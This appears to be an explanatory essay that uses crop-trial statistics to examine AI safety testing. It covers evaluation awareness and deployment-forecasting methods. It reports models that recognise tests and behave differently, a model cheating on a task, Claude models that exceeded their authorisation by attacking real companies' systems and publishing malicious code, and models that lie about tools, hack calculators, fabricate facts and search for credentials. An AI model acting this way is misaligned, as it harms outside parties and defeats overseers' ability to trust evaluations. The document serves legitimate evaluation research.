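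The source of the transcripts can therefore change which model appears most aware. Li and colleagues ranked the six models on a mixture of real transcripts, then again with each model reading only real transcripts from its own developer's models. The rank correlation was 0.83, which could mean that three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. They treat the second ranking as sounder and adjust scores from mixed transcripts towards it. This is reasonable for measuring how easily a model could recognise its own situation, but comparing models this way is like comparing crop varieties grown on different farms. It may also favour Claude models, because their transcripts look the most real to every judge.

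The judges gave these real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5, so they often called real work a test. Asking them about evaluation probably encourages that answer. A model may also recognise a test when asked but never think about it while working, so these results measure the ability to recognise tests rather than how often models do so unprompted.

### What models write about being tested

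Many models now ask, unprompted, whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models before release. The tests found that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested. The same news report says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

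OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (a report on the model's abilities and risks), which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, describes more signs of such awareness than before. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

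Models can recognise a test more often than they say so in writing. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. An AI judge rated each transcript from a behavioural audit on whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

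That figure comes closer to measuring behaviour, but it does not give *d*. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model might have made the same choice for another reason, or made a worse choice if it had thought the situation was real.

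### Changes in behaviour

The most direct way to estimate *d* is to change only whether the model believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tried this with two Anthropic models on a task that tempted them to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model cheated.

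| | No label | Labelled as a benchmark | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 | −4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 | −27 |

This is an interaction of 23 percentage points between the model and the label. Fable 5.2 cheats less in both columns, so their ranking is the same, but the label doubles the gap between the models. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. The unlabelled task was also a test, and Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised it as one, so 34% isn't necessarily how often it cheats in real use.

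Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can strengthen or suppress the signals associated with being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour, which is good evidence that awareness of being tested can change how a model behaves. Outside testers usually can't do this with the leading commercial models because companies don't share the internals.

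### Real systems mistaken for simulations

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

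Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real after about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% and ignored the question of whether it was real after the remaining 27%.

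However, a lack of awareness doesn't fully explain what the model did. Anthropic reran it from a point just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of them. When a line in the output stated that the system was live, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

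In one of the other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In another, an internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, though it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training, and found no other case as severe. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

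In a separate incident, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than through a misconfiguration. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

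These incidents show that *b* is not zero, since a model can treat a real situation as a test. They also show that *d* can be negative, because a model that believes nothing is at stake may behave worse. A tester who sees harmful behaviour in a simulation therefore can't dismiss it just because the model knew it was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

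Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Better training or greater awareness of the test could explain the improvement. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much each contributed to newer models' better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Another simulation of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because the rate of harmful actions would be low under either explanation.

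### Trial plots and farm fields

Crop trials also overstate farm yields. In Britain, winter wheat plots treated with fungicide typically yield 10 to 11 tonnes per hectare, while farms average about 8. Trial operators choose uniform ground, avoiding the poor corners and compacted edges that lower a farm's average. They also sow and spray at the right time, and plants at the edges of small plots get extra light.

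Breeders can correct for the gap between trial and farm yields because they know both. Farmers weigh their grain and governments survey the harvest, and neither measurement affects how the wheat grows. If trials average 10.5 tonnes per hectare and farms average 8, farms get about 76% of the trial yield, so a variety that yields 11.0 in trials should yield about 8.4 on an average farm. Multiplying every variety's yield by the same figure leaves the ranking unchanged. Some varieties may tolerate rougher management better than others, but breeders can check this by growing them on ordinary farms.

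Plant breeders can weigh a harvest, but AI developers have no equivalent measure of how a model behaves in use. Harmful behaviour may be rare, hard to detect and hidden in private conversations. Building tests from real users' conversations makes it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested, but developers still need to check the results against behaviour in use.

A correction measured on one model may not work for the next. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.1 cheated 1.08 times as often without the label as with it. Applying that ratio to Fable 5.2's labelled rate of 7% would have predicted a rate of about 7.5% without the label, but the actual rate was 34%.

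## Predicting performance in an untested environment

Even if AI models never detected a test, testers would still have to predict how the models would behave in untested contexts. Plant breeders make this kind of prediction with every recommendation, because a farmer's field is almost never a trial site and next season's weather is always unknown. To judge how well a trial predicts yields on such a field, breeders first need to know what kinds of environment their varieties will be grown in.

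### The target population of environments

The term "target population of environments" is usually credited to the geneticist Ralph Comstock, who used it in 1977. Werner (2022) notes in *Design and analysis of field trials* that this population includes future seasons as well as farms. Breeders can't list future seasons, so they estimate the population's make-up from weather records, soil maps and surveys of how farmers sow, irrigate and fertilise.

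They then sort environments into types. *Envirotyping for deciphering environmental impacts on crop plants* reports that breeders used maximum temperature, seasonal rainfall and subsoil acidity to define eight groups for maize in southern Africa. The software package *EnvRtype* counts how often each level of water, heat or another resource occurs during a season, and treats environments as similar if they share many of these conditions.

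Trial sites seldom represent the environments where a crop will be grown. FAO notes that breeders rarely choose sites at random, because trials tend to go where there is a collaborating institution or an interested village. *A model-based approach to assist variety evaluation in sunflower crop* (Casadebaig, Mestries and Debaeke, 2016) reports that French farmers grow sunflowers on shallow soils and with few inputs more often than the official trials do. Analysts also often discard drought-hit trials because the plots vary too much, which favours varieties that do well only in good conditions.

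One remedy is to weight each type of environment by how common it is on farms. In the table of invented yields from the first section, variety A averages 8.5 tonnes per hectare and B averages 8.0 when the three sites count equally. If 80% of farms resemble the dry site and 10% resemble each of the others, the weighted averages are 7.31 for A and 7.51 for B, so B is the better choice. However, the weighted average is noisier. If the three sites are equally precise, it is only as precise as an equal-weighted average of about 1.5 such sites.

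Reweighting can't supply conditions that are missing from the trials. In *Extending the breeder's equation to take aim at the target population*, Cooper, Powell and colleagues (2023) examined 15 wheat varieties in north-eastern Australia, using 27 environments as the trials and 26 others to represent the target. The breeders had created the trial environments at a few locations by controlling water and nitrogen. Mild water shortage made up 41% of the trial environments and 31% of the target, and severe shortage made up the rest. The varieties' average yields in the trials correlated with those in the target at 0.70. When Cooper and colleagues varied the proportions of mild and severe shortage in the trials and the target, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.07.

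Yields in the trials predicted yields in the target environments well when mild water shortage was common in both. But under severe drought, trial yields did not predict target yields, probably because other stresses accompanied drought in the target environments. Similarly, AI testers who build mock workplaces may weight their tests correctly by task and language but leave out something that comes with the task in real use. Logs of an AI model's past conversations are one possible sample of the target population.

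Casadebaig and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with a crop model, a program that simulates a plant's growth day by day from soil, weather and management data. They described each variety by 12 measured traits and ran 2,100 virtual trials. The model's ranking of varieties had a Kendall correlation of 0.41 with the ranking in real trials, which means it put about 70% of pairs of varieties in the right order. This accuracy is useful for deciding where to hold the next trial but is a weak basis for recommending one variety over another.

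### What a test site is worth

Breeders who can't test in the target environment have to test elsewhere, and a formula gives how much of the gain from selection they lose by doing so. *The Problem of Environment and Selection* (Falconer, 1952) treats performance in two environments as two separate traits with a genetic correlation, r. For crops, r is the correlation between the varieties' true yields in the two environments.

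Suppose a breeder keeps the varieties with the best results at a test site, and their measured yields average i standard deviations above the mean. Part of that lead is luck. If h is the square root of the heritability at the site, their true yields there average only i × h standard deviations above the mean. A fraction r of this lead carries over, so in the target environment they are i × h × r standard deviations above the mean. Breeders call this gain a correlated response to selection. Selecting equally strictly in the target itself would give a gain of i times the h of the target. Dividing one gain by the other gives:

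**relative gain = r × (h at the test site / h in the target)**

If r is 0.6 and h is 0.9 at the test site and 0.5 in the target environment, the relative gain is 1.08, so selecting on the precise test at the test site gives 8% more gain than selecting on the noisy test in the target environment. If r is zero, results from the test site don't help in choosing varieties for the target environment, however precise they are.

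The same formula applies when breeders select on one trait to improve another. A lecture from the University of New England in Australia applies it to selecting salmon on length to increase their weight. The table includes the lecture's two cases. The last row uses the earlier variance components, V(G) = 4, V(GE) = 6 and V(error) = 20, which give r = 4/10.

| | r | h of the test | h in the target | Relative gain |
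| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise test elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Salmon length, when weight has low heritability | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.27 |
| Salmon length, when weight has higher heritability | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 24 plots at another site instead of one plot in the target | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

In the last row, 24 plots at the wrong site give only two thirds of the gain from one plot at the right site.

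Falconer thought that selecting in another environment would seldom improve performance in the target environment more than selecting in the target itself, and that only a great increase in heritability could justify it. Because h, the square root of heritability, can't exceed 1, selecting elsewhere works better only if r, the genetic correlation between performance in the two environments, is greater than h in the target. Cooper and colleagues added a similar correlation, between the trials as a whole and the target population of environments, to the equation breeders use to predict their progress. The usual version omits it, which amounts to assuming that it equals 1.

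CIMMYT's wheat programme selects lines at Ciudad Obregón in Mexico for farmers on several continents. Juliana, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Quantitative Genetic Analysis and Genomic Prediction of Global Wheat Yields*, found that heritability was on average 44% higher there than at five sites in South Asia. The gain from selecting in Mexico, relative to selecting at the target site, averaged 0.80 for the South Asian sites and 2.6 for sites around the world, where the spread was 5.4. The 2.6 average is poor evidence that Mexico is the better place to select, because the ratio becomes very large where the target site's estimated heritability is close to zero, and the correlations came from only 42 or 43 lines. The ratio exceeded 0.5 at 82% of the sites, which is more informative.

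Estimates of r need the same care. In *Nitrogen use efficiency in bread wheat*, selecting for one trait in fully fertilised plots appeared to give 1.18 times the gain of selecting in the less fertilised target plots. But that ratio relied on an estimated r of 1.05, and a true correlation cannot exceed 1. With r set to 1, the ratio would be 1.12. The correlation also depends on which plants are in the trial. In *Phenotypic and genome-wide association analyses for nitrogen use efficiency related traits*, the correlation between maize yields with plentiful and scarce nitrogen was close to 0.70 among lines but below 0.50 among their hybrid offspring. A correlation between two deployment contexts may likewise change with the next generation of AI models.

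Across the five models that Gupta, Saha and colleagues compared in chat and tool use, the share of requests refused in chat has a correlation of −0.13 with the share of runs without a forbidden tool call. If the true correlation is near zero, a developer can't use chat tests to choose a model for work with tools, however many prompts the tests include. But five models are too few to tell, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.91 to 0.85.

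Testers can usually add prompts easily, so h in the target context can come close to 1. Testing elsewhere then gives at most r times the gain of testing in the target context, so there is little reason to prefer it. Testing elsewhere makes more sense when direct tests are slow or dangerous, as with an eight-week laboratory trial. The formula applies only to choosing between models, not to judging whether any of them meets a safety threshold.

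### When to pool contexts

A tester may have too few results from the target context for a precise estimate. Averaging them with results from a similar context makes the estimate less noisy than using them alone, but may bias it.

Suppose a model's measured scores in two contexts each have error variance V, and its true scores differ by d. The score from the target context has an expected squared error of V. Averaging the two scores halves the variance, but the average is off by d/2, so its expected squared error is V/2 + d²/4. The average is therefore better when:

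**d < √(2V)**

For a pass rate of about 90% measured with 100 independent prompts, the sampling variance V is 9 squared percentage points, and pooling is better if the true difference is less than 4.2 points. With 1,000 prompts, that threshold falls to 1.3 points.

The tester doesn't know the true difference, and the measured difference tends to be larger. The limit √(2V) is also the standard error of the measured difference, so when two contexts have identical true scores, their measured scores will differ by more than the limit about 32% of the time.

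A compromise usually does better than either choice. When d is exactly √(2V), the target score and the pooled average both have a squared error of V. Giving three quarters of the weight to the target context and one quarter to the other reduces it to 0.75V. With many contexts, statisticians apply the same idea by pulling each score towards the overall average, which they call shrinkage:

**estimate = average + [V(context) / (V(context) + V)] × (measured score − average)**

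V(context) is the variance of the true scores among contexts. If their standard deviation is 4 points and the standard error is 3, the weight is 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. If the average across contexts is 90%, a context with a measured pass rate of 80% gets an estimate of 83.6%. The mixed models that breeders fit to incomplete tables shrink estimates toward the average in the same way.

Shrinkage reduces the average squared error, in which an overestimate of safety counts the same as an equally large underestimate. With a threshold of 82%, this model would fail on the measured score and pass on the shrunken one. When the two scores disagree like this, it is better to run more tests in that context before trusting either.

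Weine, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Tradeoffs in Modeling Context Dependency in Complex Trait Genetics*, derived this rule for human genetics, where the aim is to estimate the effect of a single DNA variant on a trait. They applied it to 27 traits from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, treating men and women as two contexts. For most traits, data from men alone gave a better estimate of the effect in men for no more than about 0.1% of variants. Among variants with a clearly established effect in men, the share was much higher for some traits, such as creatinine (62%) and testosterone (100%). Separate estimates are therefore worthwhile mainly where the effects are large compared with the noise.

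Weine and colleagues also tested a form of shrinkage that estimates from all the variants together how effects typically differ between contexts. In simulations where many effects were 1.4 times as large in one context as in the other, this method predicted traits best with data from 50,000 people. With 1,000 people, plain pooling was best, because there wasn't enough data to estimate the pattern. A safety trial of six models is closer to the 1,000-person case.

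Testing each context separately for significance can also mislead. In another simulation, based on a study of fruit flies, every variant that affected lifespan did so on both diets, with an effect 1.4 times as large on a high-sugar diet. Sorting variants by whether they were significant on each diet wrongly labelled about 36% of the significant ones as specific to the high-sugar diet. An AI tester would make the same mistake by concluding that a filter works only in English because its effect is significant in English but not in Telugu.

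### Predictions from weather and soil

Breeders can also try to predict the interaction from measurements of the environment, which they call environmental covariates. The basic model resembles the Finlay–Wilkinson line, but with measured conditions in place of the average yield:

**yield = variety's baseline + Σ(variety's response × covariate) + remainder**

If one variety loses 0.3 tonnes for every extra degree of heat in March and another loses 0.1, a breeder can predict the gap between them at any site with a temperature record. But farmers buy seed before they know next March's temperature, and yearly variation can be very large. *Rapid generation advancement in soybean*, a 2026 review, cites a median r² of 0.08, a correlation of about 0.28, between the yields of the same genotypes at the same field site in two consecutive years.

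Hrachov, Piepho and colleagues (2025), in *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments*, tested several such models on rice trials in Bangladesh from 2001 to 2022. They had 40 weather and soil covariates for the summer crop. In the easier test, they left out one environment and predicted its yields using its actual weather. In the harder test, they left out a whole site and a whole year and used the site's average weather from other years, which is closer to what an adviser would know. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and observed yields.

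| | One environment left out, actual weather | Site and year left out, average weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same response to covariates for every variety | 0.618 | 0.589 |
| Own responses to two weighted combinations of covariates | 0.638 | 0.593 |
| Own responses to all 40 covariates | 0.601 | 0.577 |

In the realistic test, the best model improved the correlation by only 0.004. Even this may be an overestimate, because Hrachov and colleagues calculated the two combinations from all the data, including the environments they later left out. They suggest that the weather data were too coarse to match the plants' stages of growth or to capture conditions in irrigated fields.

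The model with 40 separate responses appeared to explain nearly all of the variety-by-year interaction and 73% of the variety-by-site interaction, but it predicted worse than the model with none because it had fitted noise. The interaction specific to one site in one year was larger than the lasting differences between varieties, and the best model reduced it by only 7%. The best model's formula also underestimated the squared error of a predicted gap between two varieties, giving 0.63 when the actual average was 0.80.

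Juliana and colleagues found much the same when they predicted yields at the target sites from DNA markers and Mexican trial results. The correlations averaged only 0.24 for South Asia and 0.28 for the rest of the world, and adding interaction terms did not improve them.

In *Rethinking genomic selection under environmental uncertainty*, Yan and Wang (2026) argue that a short list of fixed covariates can't capture thresholds or the timing of stress, and that machine-learning models should instead learn their own description of the environment. They acknowledge that the accuracy of most models often collapses in conditions unlike those of the past. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether the learned descriptions would do better.

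### Whether explanations from past seasons recur

A covariate model also provides an explanation, such as that heat at flowering hurts some varieties more than others. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, used American maize trials to test whether such explanations recur in later years. They described each environment by 16 covariates, such as heat and water supply, and calculated a weight for each covariate that gave the strength and direction of its relationship to yield. They did this for five years of trials, then separately for the following year, and compared the two sets of weights by their cosine, which is 1 if the weights have the same signs and proportions and 0 if they are unrelated.

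Over five such comparisons, the median cosine for the average yield of an environment was 0.83. For the interaction, measured as how yield changed along the main axis of genetic difference between hybrids, the median was 0.30 and the range was 0.01 to 0.82. In the 2024 trials, the cosine for average yield was 0.81, compared with the 0.83 predicted before the trials were analysed. The cosine for the interaction was 0.27.

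Noisy measurement does not seem to fully explain the mismatch, because interaction weights agreed well when the data were resampled within a single period, with cosines of 0.77 to 0.95. But the 2024 trials had only 22 usable environments for estimating 16 weights, so the choice of sites may account for some of the mismatch. The result also depends on the trait. For grain moisture, the median cosine was 0.91 for the average and 0.86 for the interaction, so some interactions recur.

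The result also depends on how the environments are split for checking. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi split them at random instead of by year, the median cosine for the yield interaction rose from 0.30 to 0.51. AI testers who mix old and new models in both halves of their data could similarly overestimate how well an explanation will hold for the next model.

### Covariates for an AI deployment

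AI developers have one advantage over breeders because they know the language, tools and system prompt of a product before launch, while breeders don't know next summer's rainfall. Other possible covariates are the length of conversations, whether the model's actions affect real systems, and how often users try to defeat its safeguards.

A scaffold's name is probably a poor covariate, because two versions of map-reduce affected DeepSeek so differently in Gringras's trial. A better covariate would be how much of the user's request reaches the model in each call.

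Gringras partly tested this idea by rerunning the same models with the answer options restored, which made their losses much more alike. But this was not a prediction for an untested context, because Gringras already knew how those models performed with map-reduce.

A predictive test would follow the design of the rice study. Testers would choose the covariates in advance, hold out an entire scaffold and the newest models, and predict those models' scores in that scaffold. They would then compare the errors with those of a baseline that assumes every model responds the same way to each covariate. The equivalent baseline was almost impossible to beat in the rice data.

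Such a test would need far more contexts than most safety trials have. With four contexts, a baseline and three covariates can fit each model's scores perfectly, even if the covariates have no real effect. The maize study had about 270 environments for its 16 covariates, and its explanation of the yield interaction still changed from year to year.

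## Forecasting a new model's behaviour from past conversations

A developer with a model already in use has records of real deployment contexts, so it doesn't have to describe them by covariates. It can sample past conversations and see how its next model would have replied. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. They call the method Deployment Simulation.

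For a breeder, this would be like growing a new variety in a random sample of last season's fields, with the same soil and weather. Such a sample represents the target population of environments well if next season resembles the last.

### The method and the data

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
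2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use an AI grader to count each known kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four successive models, the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so there were three releases to forecast. The grader looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample included only users who let OpenAI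 use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, other companies' software built on the models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after release. They first looked at the actual rates the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, though not strictly in advance.

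### Forecasts of direction

OpenAI's usual safety tests include difficult prompts taken from past conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation as ways of predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 changes. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these and the difficult prompts for 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

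The difficult prompts missed six of the larger changes, three of which concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 out of 10 right and the difficult prompts get 7, which is weak evidence that the simulation is better. But a test that every model passes can't predict an increase, and extremist content became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

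Williams and colleagues forecast the direction of change by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of its predecessor. The old model serves as a check variety, so an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. The same error would remain in a forecast of the rate itself.

### Forecasts of rates

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means that the model uses a web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

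| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. It also forecast that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but calculator hacking tripled, so that forecast was 21 times too low.

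Across all three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which means that an actual rate of 10 would typically have a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Both figures overstate the quality of the forecasts. Some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that puts the common ones above the rare ones will have a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

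Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of the simulation against this assumption of no change. For each behaviour, they scored a forecast rate p by how improbable it made the actual count:

**score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N**

N is the number of real replies graded, and K is the number of those that showed the behaviour. The simulation had the lower (better) score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence that it was more accurate (p = 0.66).

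The average depends heavily on three common behaviours. Compared with the other method, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and best on lying about tools. An earlier version of the analysis had p = 0.20, partly because someone had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Because a few behaviours affect the result so much, the test doesn't show that the two methods are equally good either.

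The simulation was closer to the observed rate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9. Grouping behaviours by how much they later changed puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage among those that changed most, and a developer can't group them this way before release. But developers mainly want warning of large changes, which a no-change forecast can't provide.

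For six of nine kinds of disallowed content, the simulation also predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the results.

The automated search for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. A search of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the search reliably catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, then no new kind occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies.

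A forecast can match the later rate even when both are wrong, because the same grader produces both and will miss the same misbehaviour in each case. For deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what the model intended.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation treats the model differently from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. The error then splits into two ratios:

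**forecast / actual rate = (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate) × (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations)**

The first ratio on the right is the fidelity error. Its conversations are the correct ones, so any gap comes from the simulation. The second ratio is the error from a shift in use, because only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel.

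The largest forecasting errors were mostly fidelity error. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the fidelity error for calculator hacking must have been at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real product, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also needs a browsing tool, so a small difference in how that tool worked could have suppressed it.

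Use had little time to shift, because the GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January and the GPT-5.4 ones from 12 to 26 March. The equivalent in a crop trial would be using last month's weather to forecast this month's. The low shift error is therefore good evidence about a routine update within one product, but little evidence about a release that changes what people use the model for.

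For the median behaviour, rates varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which they did not do themselves.

### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with much older models. People shared these chats in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Three of the newer models each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

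Forecasts from WildChat were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the error for dishonesty and similar behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

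Predictions thus lose surprisingly little accuracy when they are based on two-year-old conversations from a self-selected group of users. One reason may be that much of the accuracy comes from knowing which behaviours are common, and this changes slowly. The modest figure of 63.9% is a better guide to how useful WildChat is for choosing between models. WildChat may also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because all its conversations were with ChatGPT.

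### Recognition of replayed conversations

Replayed conversations contain few of the signs that give a test away. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. AI monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored. The table gives the results as percentages.

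| | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89 | 0 | 0.84 |

Suppose that recognising a test makes a model behave safely 10 percentage points more often. With the recognition rates in the first column, the earlier formula for how much tests overestimate safety, (a − b) × d, gives more than 9 points for a traditional test and close to zero for the simulation.

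This comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations. In a real forecast, the new model reads its predecessor's replies and could treat a change of style partway through as unusual. The chat figures don't cover that situation, but in the coding-agent tests described below, GPT-5.5 continued sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat needs only text, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

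They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The result depends on how good the judge is. For two later releases, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated continuation about 42% of the time. The simulator will probably also be less realistic when a new model takes a very different route from the original session, because the record then contains fewer of the responses the simulator needs.

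### Use in later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as still experimental, with sometimes significant biases. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the median fidelity error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much that the forecasts and the actual rates were no longer comparable.

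A simulation of employees' coding work predicted an increase in severe misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Severe misbehaviour means actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when employees used the model. This is encouraging, but some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on use of the previous model.

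OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53% (95% interval roughly 30% to 69%). However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

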